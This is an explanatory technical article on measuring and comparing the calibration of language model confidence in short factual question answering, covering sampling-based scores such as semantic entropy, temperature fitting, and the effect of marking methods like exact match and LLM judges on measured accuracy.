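# Calibration of language model uncertainty in question answering, and how to compare it across training regimes

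## What it means for a model's confidence in an answer to be calibrated

A language model is calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A wrong answer to a factual question usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so researchers look for a way to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, then check those estimates against the facts. Further training can change a model's calibration, so they also compare the same model before and after a given kind of training.

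Suppose someone asks a model "What metal has the highest melting point?" ten times independently, sampling each reply from the model's probabilities. Four replies are "Tungsten", two are "It is tungsten", one is "Wolfram" (another name for tungsten), two are "Rhenium" and one is "Osmium".

Seven of the ten replies name tungsten, and rhenium is the runner-up. This is only a rough measure of how strongly the model leans towards tungsten, since seven out of ten is compatible with an underlying share anywhere from about 40% to 89%, by the usual 95% interval. The count also doesn't show whether tungsten is right (it is), because a model that picked up a common mistake in training could repeat it ten times out of ten. Nor does disagreement among the replies prove error. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022) mentions a request to name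 a composite integer between 1 and 100. Random guesses would be right about three times in four, but would mostly differ from one another. Finding out whether a 70% share should count as a 70% chance of being right requires many questions with known answers, not just more replies to one question.

### Confidence, uncertainty, calibration, discrimination

A confidence score applies to one answer. In the melting-point example, where the score is each answer's share of the replies, tungsten gets 0.7, rhenium 0.2 and osmium 0.1. An uncertainty score applies to the whole question and measures how much the model's possible answers vary. The simplest is the number of distinct answers, which is three for the melting-point question and one for a question that gets the same reply every time. An uncertainty score therefore doesn't have to be a probability. According to *Large Language Model Failures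 from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), confidence helps someone decide whether to accept an answer, while uncertainty helps them decide whether to rely on the model for the question at all or pass it to a person.

Calibration compares confidence with outcomes. Write $S$ for the confidence score and let $C$ equal 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Perfect calibration then means

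$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports calibration results for OpenAI's GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time. A reader who trusted GPT-3.5's probabilities would therefore expect about 4% of those answers to be wrong, when 45% were. Good calibration does not eliminate errors, since a perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

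Discrimination is the extent to which wrong answers get higher uncertainty, or lower confidence, than right ones. If a model gets seven of ten questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, since the scores don't help identify the three errors. If it instead gives the right answers 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.95, discrimination is perfect, because a cut-off at 0.97 catches every error, but calibration is terrible, because the answers given 0.95 are never right. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, depends only on the ranking, and Kadavath and colleagues describe it as indifferent to calibration. An uncertainty score such as the number of distinct answers can be tested for discrimination directly, but it must be converted into a probability before it can be tested for calibration. Papers often use the word "calibration"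 for both properties, but a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Why free-form answers are harder than multiple choice

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

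$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The sampling temperature controls how strongly the model favors the most probable tokens. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Near zero, the model picks the most probable token every time, so the ten replies about the metal would all be the same and counting them would be pointless.

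When a multiple-choice prompt lists the options as (A), (B) and (C), the model answers with one letter, and the next-token probability of that letter serves as the confidence score. A free-form answer has no single token that can be used this way. In the melting-point example, the model splits its 0.7 probability for tungsten over three strings, and the most likely string has a probability of only 0.4. The first token's probability doesn't measure confidence in the answer either, because "It" could begin a sentence about any metal. Length also lowers an answer's probability. If every token in a ten-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.35, even if the model's confidence in the stated fact is high.

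Wording can greatly change the probability a model assigns to an answer. Jiang, Araki and colleagues give an example in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* in which the right description of a character is "devoted". The model they tested assigned that word a probability of 0.04 and "dedicated" 0.94. Wording also makes answers harder to mark. They left free-form questions out of their study because a paraphrase of the right answer is still right, and they had no dependable way to mark it. One way to reduce the effect of wording on measured confidence is to sample several answers and group those with the same meaning before calculating uncertainty, which is the idea behind semantic entropy.

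To be calibrated on multiple-choice questions, a model only has to weigh the listed options against each other. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", so that the model also had to judge whether any of the remaining options was right, both accuracy and calibration got much worse.

### Kinds of training

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The training loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a passage continues with "tungsten" in seven cases out of ten, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "tungsten" a probability of 0.7. This gives some reason to expect a base model's probabilities to track frequencies in its training text, though a frequent continuation may still be false.

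Everything after that stage goes by the name of post-training, and four methods matter here:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to example answers. In standard SFT for question answering, each question comes with one reference answer, and the loss keeps falling as the probability of that one string approaches 1. That holds even for questions the model could not have answered beforehand.
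- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Nothing in the procedure asks the probabilities to match how often a response is right.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model generate responses and makes the ones that score well more probable, where the score comes from a second model trained on people's preferences.
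- Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward replaces that score with a check against the reference answer, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

Rewarding a model for correct answers could harm its calibration. Take a group of questions on which a model's first candidate answer is right 70% of the time, its second 20% and its third 10%. If the model gives its candidates in those same proportions, its average reward is $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$. If it always gives the first candidate, its average reward is 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time. Confidence measured by how often the model repeats an answer then approaches 100%, even on the 30% of questions it gets wrong.

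Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the model uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an add-on of rank 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Researchers can also switch off the add-on to recover the base model, which is useful for before-and-after comparisons.

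### Three sets of questions

Most experiments on short factual answers use the same few datasets, which differ in who wrote the questions and what text the model is given.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Quiz writers supplied the questions and answers, and the researchers searched for supporting documents afterwards, so a test can include the documents or leave them out. Kadavath and colleagues showed their models only ten other trivia questions with answers, as a guide to format, and the models had to answer from memory. About 93% of the reference answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and for these the list of accepted answers also includes Wikipedia's alternative names for the same thing. Some valid answers are still missing. Of 100 supposed errors by an early reading system, Joshi and colleagues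 judged three to be valid answers that weren't on the list, and in three more the reference answer was wrong.

To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. The model sees the paragraph, and the answer is always a stretch of it, so the model's confidence on SQuAD concerns reading more than memory. For each question set aside for testing, the team collected at least two more answers from other workers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) describes a later version that adds questions the passage does not answer.

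NQ-Open is derived from Natural Questions, a Google dataset of real, anonymized search queries. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues gave each query to an annotator along with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The annotator marked a paragraph and a short answer, if the page had them. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) kept only the questions with a short answer of at most five tokens and removed the pages, so the model gets no passage unless the experimenter adds a search step. That left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. A typical question is what the "zip" in zip code stands for (Zone Improvement Plan).

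Lee and colleagues point out that people who type a query into Google mostly don't know the answer, whereas the writers of TriviaQA and SQuAD questions did, and they tended to leave hints. The team also made a version of SQuAD without passages. One of its questions, about which other auto club "chose to simplify the divide", is close to meaningless without the paragraph it came from. If a model's answers to a question like that vary, the question may well be the cause.

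### Early findings, 2020 to 2023

The first results come from models that are now several generations old. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned as classifiers, were calibrated on data resembling their training data. A year later, Jiang and colleagues found that T5, BART and GPT-2, which generate answers, were poorly calibrated. Their main system, a T5 model fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets, got 44% of a hard multiple-choice set right, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.22. Most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1.

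In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues reported that large pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and that calibration improved with size. Size probably doesn't fully explain why their results differ from those of Jiang's team, because Jiang's team scored the full text of each option, while Kadavath's scored only its letter. Kadavath's team also found that the format of the question matters a good deal.

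OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training made GPT-4's calibration much worse on part of MMLU, an exam-style multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Before post-training, the model's confidence had closely matched its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar in a quick test of models trained with RLHF, but a single temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration on three different test sets. This suggests that the training had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. Hu and colleagues reviewed the reports for about two dozen major model releases since GPT-4's and found no calibration measurements. Outside studies have measured the effect of post-training, with conflicting results. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that a DPO-trained model was significantly miscalibrated where its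 base model was not, while *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports better calibration after post-training.

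## Sampling answers and turning them into an uncertainty score

Studies of post-training may disagree about calibration partly because they use different scores for a model's confidence. Six scores are common in work on question answering.

| Score | How to get it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities |
| Token entropy | Average the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the answer | The whole distribution at each token |
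| P(True) | Ask the model whether the answer is true and read off the probability of "True" | A second prompt and token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | A second prompt |
| Agreement | Take the share of sampled answers that match | Several samples and a way to match them |
| Semantic entropy | Group the samples by meaning and take the entropy of the groups | Several samples and a way to group them |

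### Scores that need only one answer

Sequence probability falls as answers get longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. For a ten-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.35 and the geometric mean is 0.9. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction but say it has little theoretical justification. The correction assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, doubt this for datasets such as TriviaQA, where the reference answers are short and a long answer may itself be a bad sign.

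Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each step. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, the entropy at that step is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log_2 p_t(v).$$

The entropy at a generation step is 1.16 bits if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0 if one token has probability 1. The answer's score is the average entropy over all the steps. Like sequence probability, this score mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording.

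Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True). They give the model the question and a proposed answer in a second prompt, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and use the probability of "A" as the confidence score. Farquhar's team tested a version that also lists other sampled answers and includes up to 20 examples already marked true or false, so it needs some labelled data.

Stated confidence requires only text output, so it can be used with any model. But models tend to state the same few high numbers whatever the question. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, how uncertain it was about its answers to TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 42 percentage points. The AUROC was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly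 chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

Agreement among samples has done better in direct comparisons. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions, with 16 samples per question. The AUROC was 0.83 for agreement, 0.60 for P(True) and 0.56 for stated confidence. Calibration error, in a version that gives large gaps extra weight, was 0.25, 0.70 and 0.78 respectively. Stated confidence also failed a basic test of consistency. A model's confidence in rival answers to one question should add up to 1, but the stated numbers missed 1 by about 5 on average, because the model gave near-certainty to several incompatible answers. (Agreement passes this test automatically, since shares always add up to 1.)

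*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. It compares four scores on 685,000 long answers that up to 20 models gave to science and mathematics questions: stated confidence, P(True), a score built from token probabilities, and agreement. Only agreement was well calibrated, and differences in sampling can't explain this because all four scores used the same saved answers.

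### Grouping answers by meaning

Agreement requires a rule for when two answers match. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) points out the trouble with comparing wording: the survey notes that such scores show perfect agreement only when the answers are identical strings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to get around this. The version that works from counts alone has four steps:

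1. Sample $N$ answers to the question independently, at a temperature well above zero.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with the first member of each existing group, in order. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that group and the search stops. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Divide the size of each group by $N$ to get its share, $p(C_j) = |C_j| / N$.
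4. Compute the entropy of the shares:

$$SE = -\sum_j p(C_j) \log_2 p(C_j).$$

The result is 0 if every answer is in the same group and $\log_2 N$ if no two answers match, which is 3.17 bits for nine answers.

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the other way round, so the two-way test puts them in different groups. The comparison includes the question, because an answer like "Paris" is not a claim without it. The test usually uses a small classifier such as DeBERTa, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead.

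When token probabilities are available, researchers can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting the answers. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94 nats (using the natural logarithm). Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. Farquhar's team found that counting the answers worked about as well.

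"Semantic entropy" can refer to different formulas. The estimator in the 2023 paper averages $-\log p(C_j)$ over the groups with equal weight, while the 2024 paper weights each group by its probability. If two groups have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the first gives 1.08 bits and the second 0.92.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning helps the uncertainty score distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Farquhar's team found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True).

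The grouping is fairly accurate on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment classifier against 300 hand-labelled generations and found it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about passages. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, audited the groups for 100 Natural Questions items and found 94% accuracy. In most of the errors, the classifier had put differently worded refusals to answer in separate groups. They also found that such classifiers often fail to match "20" with "twenty" and sometimes match dates that are a day apart, so they converted numbers and dates to a standard form before grouping.

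*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports less favorable results. It compares automatic groups with groups made by people, using three measures on which 1 is a perfect match. An entailment classifier, a general language model and a method based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) all scored between 0.60 and 0.89. The embedding method groups answers whose embeddings are close together. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) develops this method into a version of semantic entropy that needs no entailment classifier.

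### A worked example

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, list nine answers sampled from LLaMA3-8B to an NQ-Open question asking for one reason South Carolina gave for seceding from the Union. The reference answer is "To preserve slavery". Four answers are "Preservation of slavery", with or without "The" in front. One is "The issue of slavery" and one is "The threat to its right to own slaves". The other three cite states' rights.

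If all six answers about slavery form one group, the split is 6 to 3 and the entropy is

$$-\left(\tfrac{6}{9} \log_2 \tfrac{6}{9} + \tfrac{3}{9} \log_2 \tfrac{3}{9}\right) \approx 0.918 \text{ bits, or } 0.637 \text{ nats.}$$

There are two common ways to get a confidence score from this 6-to-3 split. The first is the largest group's share of the answers, which is 6/9, or 0.67. The second is $e$ raised to the power of minus the entropy in nats, which is 0.53. The second score is the inverse of the effective number of answers. Here that number is 1.89, meaning the split is as uncertain as a choice between 1.89 equally likely answers. The two scores are equal when all the groups are the same size, and otherwise the second is lower.

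The same samples can therefore yield different calibration errors, depending on the score. Suppose a model is right on two thirds of the questions where its answers split 6 to 3. On those questions, the largest share is perfectly calibrated, while the entropy-based score is too low by 0.14. The two scores can also rank questions differently. A 6-1-1-1 split has a larger largest share than a 5-4 split, which implies more confidence, but it also has higher entropy (1.45 bits against 0.99), which implies less.

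The grouping matters just as much. Whether "The issue of slavery" means the same as "Preservation of slavery" is a judgment call, and a strict classifier might say no. These are the results for four ways to group the nine answers:

| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy (bits) | Largest share | $e^{-\text{entropy in nats}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All slavery answers together | 6, 3 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
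| "The threat…" on its own | 5, 3, 1 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| "The threat…" and "The issue…" each on their own | 4, 3, 1, 1 | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Exact wording only | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Even with a fixed classifier, the result can depend on the order of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues compare each answer only with a group's first member, arguing that sameness of meaning is transitive: if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This takes 10 comparisons instead of 36 for the 6-to-3 split, but a classifier's judgments need not be transitive. Suppose it matches "The issue of slavery" with every other answer about slavery, but does not match "The threat to its right to own slaves" with "Preservation of slavery". In the printed order, "Preservation of slavery" comes first, so "The threat…" starts its own group and the entropy is 1.35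 bits. If "The issue of slavery" came first, all six answers about slavery would form one group and the entropy would be 0.92 bits. Shuffling the answers several times and regrouping them each time would show how often this happens.

### When spread does not reflect uncertainty

All of these sampling scores assume what Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness, which means that the probability that the model generates an answer equals the model's confidence that the answer is right. This equality isn't guaranteed. Sampled answers vary because a random number generator chooses among tokens, and changing the temperature changes how much they vary without changing what the model has learned.

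The assumption fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Li and colleagues drew ten answers per SQuAD question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and found that for about 12% of its wrong answers, all ten outputs were identical. In one of their examples, the model answered nine times out of nine that the Broncos wore orange in Super Bowl 50, when they wore white. The entropy is 0 and both confidence scores are 1, just as they would be for a consistently correct answer, and drawing more samples would not help. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly limit their aim to detecting "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with the random seed, and exclude mistakes the model has learned consistently from its training data.

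The opposite failure occurs when right answers end up in several groups, which raises the entropy on questions the model can answer. Li and colleagues blame this for weak results on NQ-Open, and they print four examples from it that they marked as right despite high entropy. In the clearest example, the question is about the main characteristic of American society after the Second World War. The reference answer is strong economic growth, and all nine samples mention growth or prosperity. But one adds suburbanization, another political conservatism, and a third low unemployment. An answer with an extra claim entails the shorter answer, but the shorter answer doesn't entail it, so the two-way test separates them.

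Their other examples are less clear-cut. When asked where hydrogen peroxide in the body comes from, the model gave answers that included neutrophils (a kind of white blood cell), "certain cells" and catalase. Catalase is an enzyme that breaks hydrogen peroxide down, so some of that spread reflects a real error. For the border between India and Pakistan, the reference answer is the International Border, but some samples name only the Line of Control, which is the dividing line in Kashmir. The secession question asks for "one reason", so more than one answer is acceptable. High entropy on NQ-Open therefore has at least three sources, of which better grouping would remove only the first: extra detail, questions with several acceptable answers, and real uncertainty.

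Long answers are especially likely to be separated even when they agree. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct descriptions of what happens to heated ice, which the two-way test separates because they present the information in a different order. Asking for short answers avoids some of these errors.

Matta and colleagues tested the assumption less directly, by checking whether shares behave like probabilities. They compared the model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, when it was given the answer to the first. The second step can't be harder than the whole question, but the model was less confident about it in 31% of cases. Rewording a question also changed the share by 0.16 on average. Some of this is noise, since with 16 samples and an underlying share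 of 0.5, two runs of the same question would differ by about 0.14 on average.

### Temperature and number of samples

A temperature near zero defeats the purpose of sampling because the answers barely vary, while a very high one produces answers the model would rarely give otherwise. Researchers don't agree on which value in between to use. Kuhn and colleagues used 0.5, Li and colleagues 0.8, and Farquhar and colleagues 1.0. Li's and Farquhar's teams also generated a separate answer at a temperature of 0.1 or less and graded that one for correctness, so their uncertainty scores and correctness labels came from different outputs.

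Simply raising the temperature does not reliably improve discrimination. Li and colleagues report results for three untuned models on three datasets at several temperatures. Increasing the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 raised the AUROC in five of the nine model-dataset pairs and lowered it in four. At 1.2, with twelve samples instead of nine, the AUROC was higher than at 0.8 in only three pairs.

Most studies draw about ten samples. Lamb and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on Natural Questions. Discrimination hardly changed, while calibration improved up to about ten samples and only slightly after that. This makes sense because a rough count is often enough to tell scattered answers from unanimous ones, but calibration depends on the exact share of samples that agree. Small samples also miss rare answers. An answer with a 5% probability will be missing from a set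 of nine samples 63% of the time, so entropy computed from counts tends to be too low.

### Fitting the temperature to labelled data

Lamb and colleagues asked whether a temperature chosen from data would work better than a conventional one. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions without passages, and on SQuAD with passages. For each model and dataset, they used about 60,000 questions to fit a single temperature that maximizes the probability of the reference answers' tokens. They also tried a variant that spreads out the probabilities wherever the model's top token is wrong. They used another 2,000 questions to choose between settings and 2,000 more to test the result.

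The table shows the calibration error when the confidence score is a group's share of ten samples. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins with equal numbers of answers. The fixed temperatures were 0.5 and 1.0.

| Model | Dataset | Fitted temperature | Error at the two fixed settings | Error at the fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TriviaQA | 1.26 | 0.184, 0.070 | 0.049 |
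| Llama | Natural Questions | 2.00 | 0.356, 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Llama | SQuAD | 1.38 | 0.047, 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 1.80 | 0.308, 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Qwen | Natural Questions | 2.41 | 0.487, 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Qwen | SQuAD | 1.75 | 0.051, 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Mistral | TriviaQA | 1.18 | 0.175, 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Mistral | Natural Questions | 1.70 | 0.300, 0.087 | 0.055 |
| Mistral | SQuAD | 1.09 | 0.060, 0.081 | 0.104 |

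Where the models had to answer from memory, fitting the temperature beat both fixed settings in five of six cases and roughly matched the better one in the sixth. On SQuAD, where the models answered about 95% of questions correctly and had little miscalibration to remove, it made calibration slightly worse for all three. According to the paper, 1.0 was usually the worse of the two fixed settings, which is hard to reconcile with fitted temperatures above 1.0. The comparison between the fixed settings therefore deserves less weight than the improvement over both.

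The fit also improved discrimination. For Qwen, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.83 at the better fixed setting to 0.85 on TriviaQA, from 0.75 to 0.77 on Natural Questions, and from 0.67 to 0.78 on SQuAD. These figures are for answers taken from the largest group. When the team graded a separately generated answer instead, the SQuAD figure was only 0.71, probably because that answer need not belong to the largest group.

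Using a small network to set a different temperature for each token generally did worse than using the single temperature. Lamb and colleagues think this more flexible method overfits to common filler words, which have little bearing on whether an answer is right. The fitted temperatures in the table range from 1.09 to 2.41, so a value that works well for one model or dataset may work badly for another.

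### Mapping entropy to a probability

Raising $e$ to minus the entropy gives a number between 0 and 1 without any labelled data, but nothing guarantees that it matches accuracy. In particular, it always assigns 1 to a unanimous set of answers. The alternative is to learn the mapping from questions with correctness labels. Jenane and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $A$ and $B$, in

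$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A s + B)}},$$

where $s$ is the uncertainty score. They apply it to an entropy computed from embeddings, but it works for any score. The fit chooses the values of $A$ and $B$ that make the observed labels most probable, using questions set aside for the purpose.

Suppose the fit gives $A = 1.2$ and $B = -1.5$, with entropy in bits. The 6-to-3 split on secession then has an estimated 60% chance of being right. Nine different answers get 9%, and nine identical ones get 82% rather than 100%, because some unanimous answers in the labelled data were wrong. The mapping can't distinguish the wrong unanimous answers from the right ones. As long as $A$ is positive, the mapping keeps the questions in the same order, so it can correct calibration but can't change the AUROC.

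Errors in the labels carry over to the fitted mapping. If the marking wrongly rejects a tenth of the right answers, the fitted probabilities will be too low, and a test that uses labels marked the same way will not reveal the error.

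## Marking answers right or wrong against reference answers

Label errors can distort fitted mappings and every measure of calibration or discrimination, except for a few checks that need no labels. These measures compare a score with correctness labels, so an apparent change in the model may really be a change in how its answers were marked. Most studies have too many answers to mark by hand, so they use a program that compares each answer with the dataset's reference answer. The program can mark a right answer wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong answer right (a false acceptance).

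Li and colleagues count an answer as right if it matches the reference answer exactly. If it doesn't, they still count it as right if DeBERTa, a small entailment classifier, classifies the reference answer as entailing it, given the question.

### Exact match

An exact-match program typically lowercases the model's answer and the reference answers, strips punctuation and articles, and accepts the model's answer only if it is then identical to a reference answer. It rarely accepts a wrong answer unless the reference answer is wrong, but it rejects every right answer that isn't among the references. For example, if a model is asked what Beijing used to be called, "Jicheng" is correct, but the program rejects it because the reference answer is "Peking".

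This example comes from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), which tested 12 systems on 301 NQ-Open questions. Two of the researchers marked the 1,490 distinct answers by hand, and a third person settled disagreements. The table shows four of the systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered from memory, while EMDR² and DPR are fine-tuned systems that search Wikipedia first.

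| System | Accuracy by exact match | Accuracy by human marking | Right answers that exact match rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, since every exact match still counted as right under human marking. EMDR² was the best of all 12 systems by exact match, but InstructGPT with examples was the best by human marking. Both InstructGPT rows come from the same model, and its false rejection rate fell by 27 points when examples showed it the short format of the reference answers. Fine-tuning on reference answers teaches the same format, so it should also reduce false rejections.

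Exact match marked 493 right answers wrong. About half gave the reference answer in different words. Another 21% answered questions that have several acceptable answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference answer. Most of the rest came from ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.

### Word overlap

Word overlap gives partial credit. If an answer has $n$ words, the reference answer has $m$ and they share $k$, the F1 score is

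$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n + m}.$$

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision ($k/n$) and recall ($k/m$), where $k$ is the number of words the model's answer shares with the reference answer, $n$ is the number of words in the model's answer, and $m$ is the number in the reference. ROUGE-L works the same way, except that $k$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. To turn the score into a right-or-wrong label, researchers choose a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

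*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example of each kind of error. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the right answer fails. Asked how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* has, a model answers "23 episodes". The reference answer is "24 episodes", so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes at either threshold.

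The threshold effectively limits the length of the answer. When the reference answer is one word, a right answer of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$, so it passes only if it has at most five words at a threshold of 0.3, or three at 0.5. Using recall alone removes the penalty for length, but "tungsten, rhenium or osmium" then gets full marks when the reference answer is "tungsten".

The format of the answers can therefore affect measured accuracy more than their content does. In the same study, Mistral-7B answered TriviaQA questions with and without five example questions and answers in the prompt. The examples raised its accuracy from 29.0% to 53.8% when answers were marked by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, but only from 64.8% to 69.7% when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked them. On NQ-Open, the examples raised accuracy from 7.8% to 20.9% by ROUGE-L but lowered it from 39.0% to 35.8%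 by GPT-4o-mini.

### Entailment by a small model

The result of an entailment check depends on its direction. In the two-stage rule, the reference answer has to entail the model's answer. For example, the question might be when the US flag gained its 50th star. If the reference answer is "July 4, 1960" and the model's answer is "1960", the check succeeds because the full date implies the year. If the two answers are swapped, the check fails, even though the model's answer is right and more informative than the reference.

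The rule therefore tends to reject answers that contain extra detail. Strictly applied, it also rejects the sentence about Jane Austen, since "1813" doesn't imply anything about who wrote the book. On the other hand, it is lenient towards vague answers. "Tungsten" entails "a metal", so "a metal" could pass as the answer to which metal has the highest melting point. (Real classifiers don't follow the logic this strictly, so some of these answers will get a different label in practice.)

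Checking instead whether the answer entails the reference would allow extra detail, even when it is false, because "tungsten, which melts at 500 °C" entails "tungsten". Requiring entailment in both directions, as researchers do when they group sampled answers, rejects answers that are more detailed or vaguer than the reference. Whichever direction is checked, a small classifier may not have learned enough to connect "Jicheng" with "Peking".

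### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and instructed to decide whether the model's answer is right. Judges recognize paraphrases much better than the other methods do. Exact match marked 493 right answers wrong. Of these, InstructGPT as a judge rejected 149, GPT-4 as a judge rejected 137, and BEM, a small classifier trained on pairs of answers that people had compared, rejected 217.

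Automatic judges sometimes accepted wrong answers that were long and contained invented details. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 such answers from InstructGPT when it was prompted without examples. InstructGPT as a judge accepted 30 of them, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. In one case, InstructGPT wrote a detailed answer naming Jack Nicholson as the winner of the 1975 Oscar for best actor. He won in 1976 for a film released in 1975, so the question is slightly ambiguous.

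These errors reversed a comparison. Adding 64 examples to the prompt lowered measured accuracy from 77.1% to 67.8% when InstructGPT marked the answers, but raised it from 71.4% to 75.8% when humans marked them.

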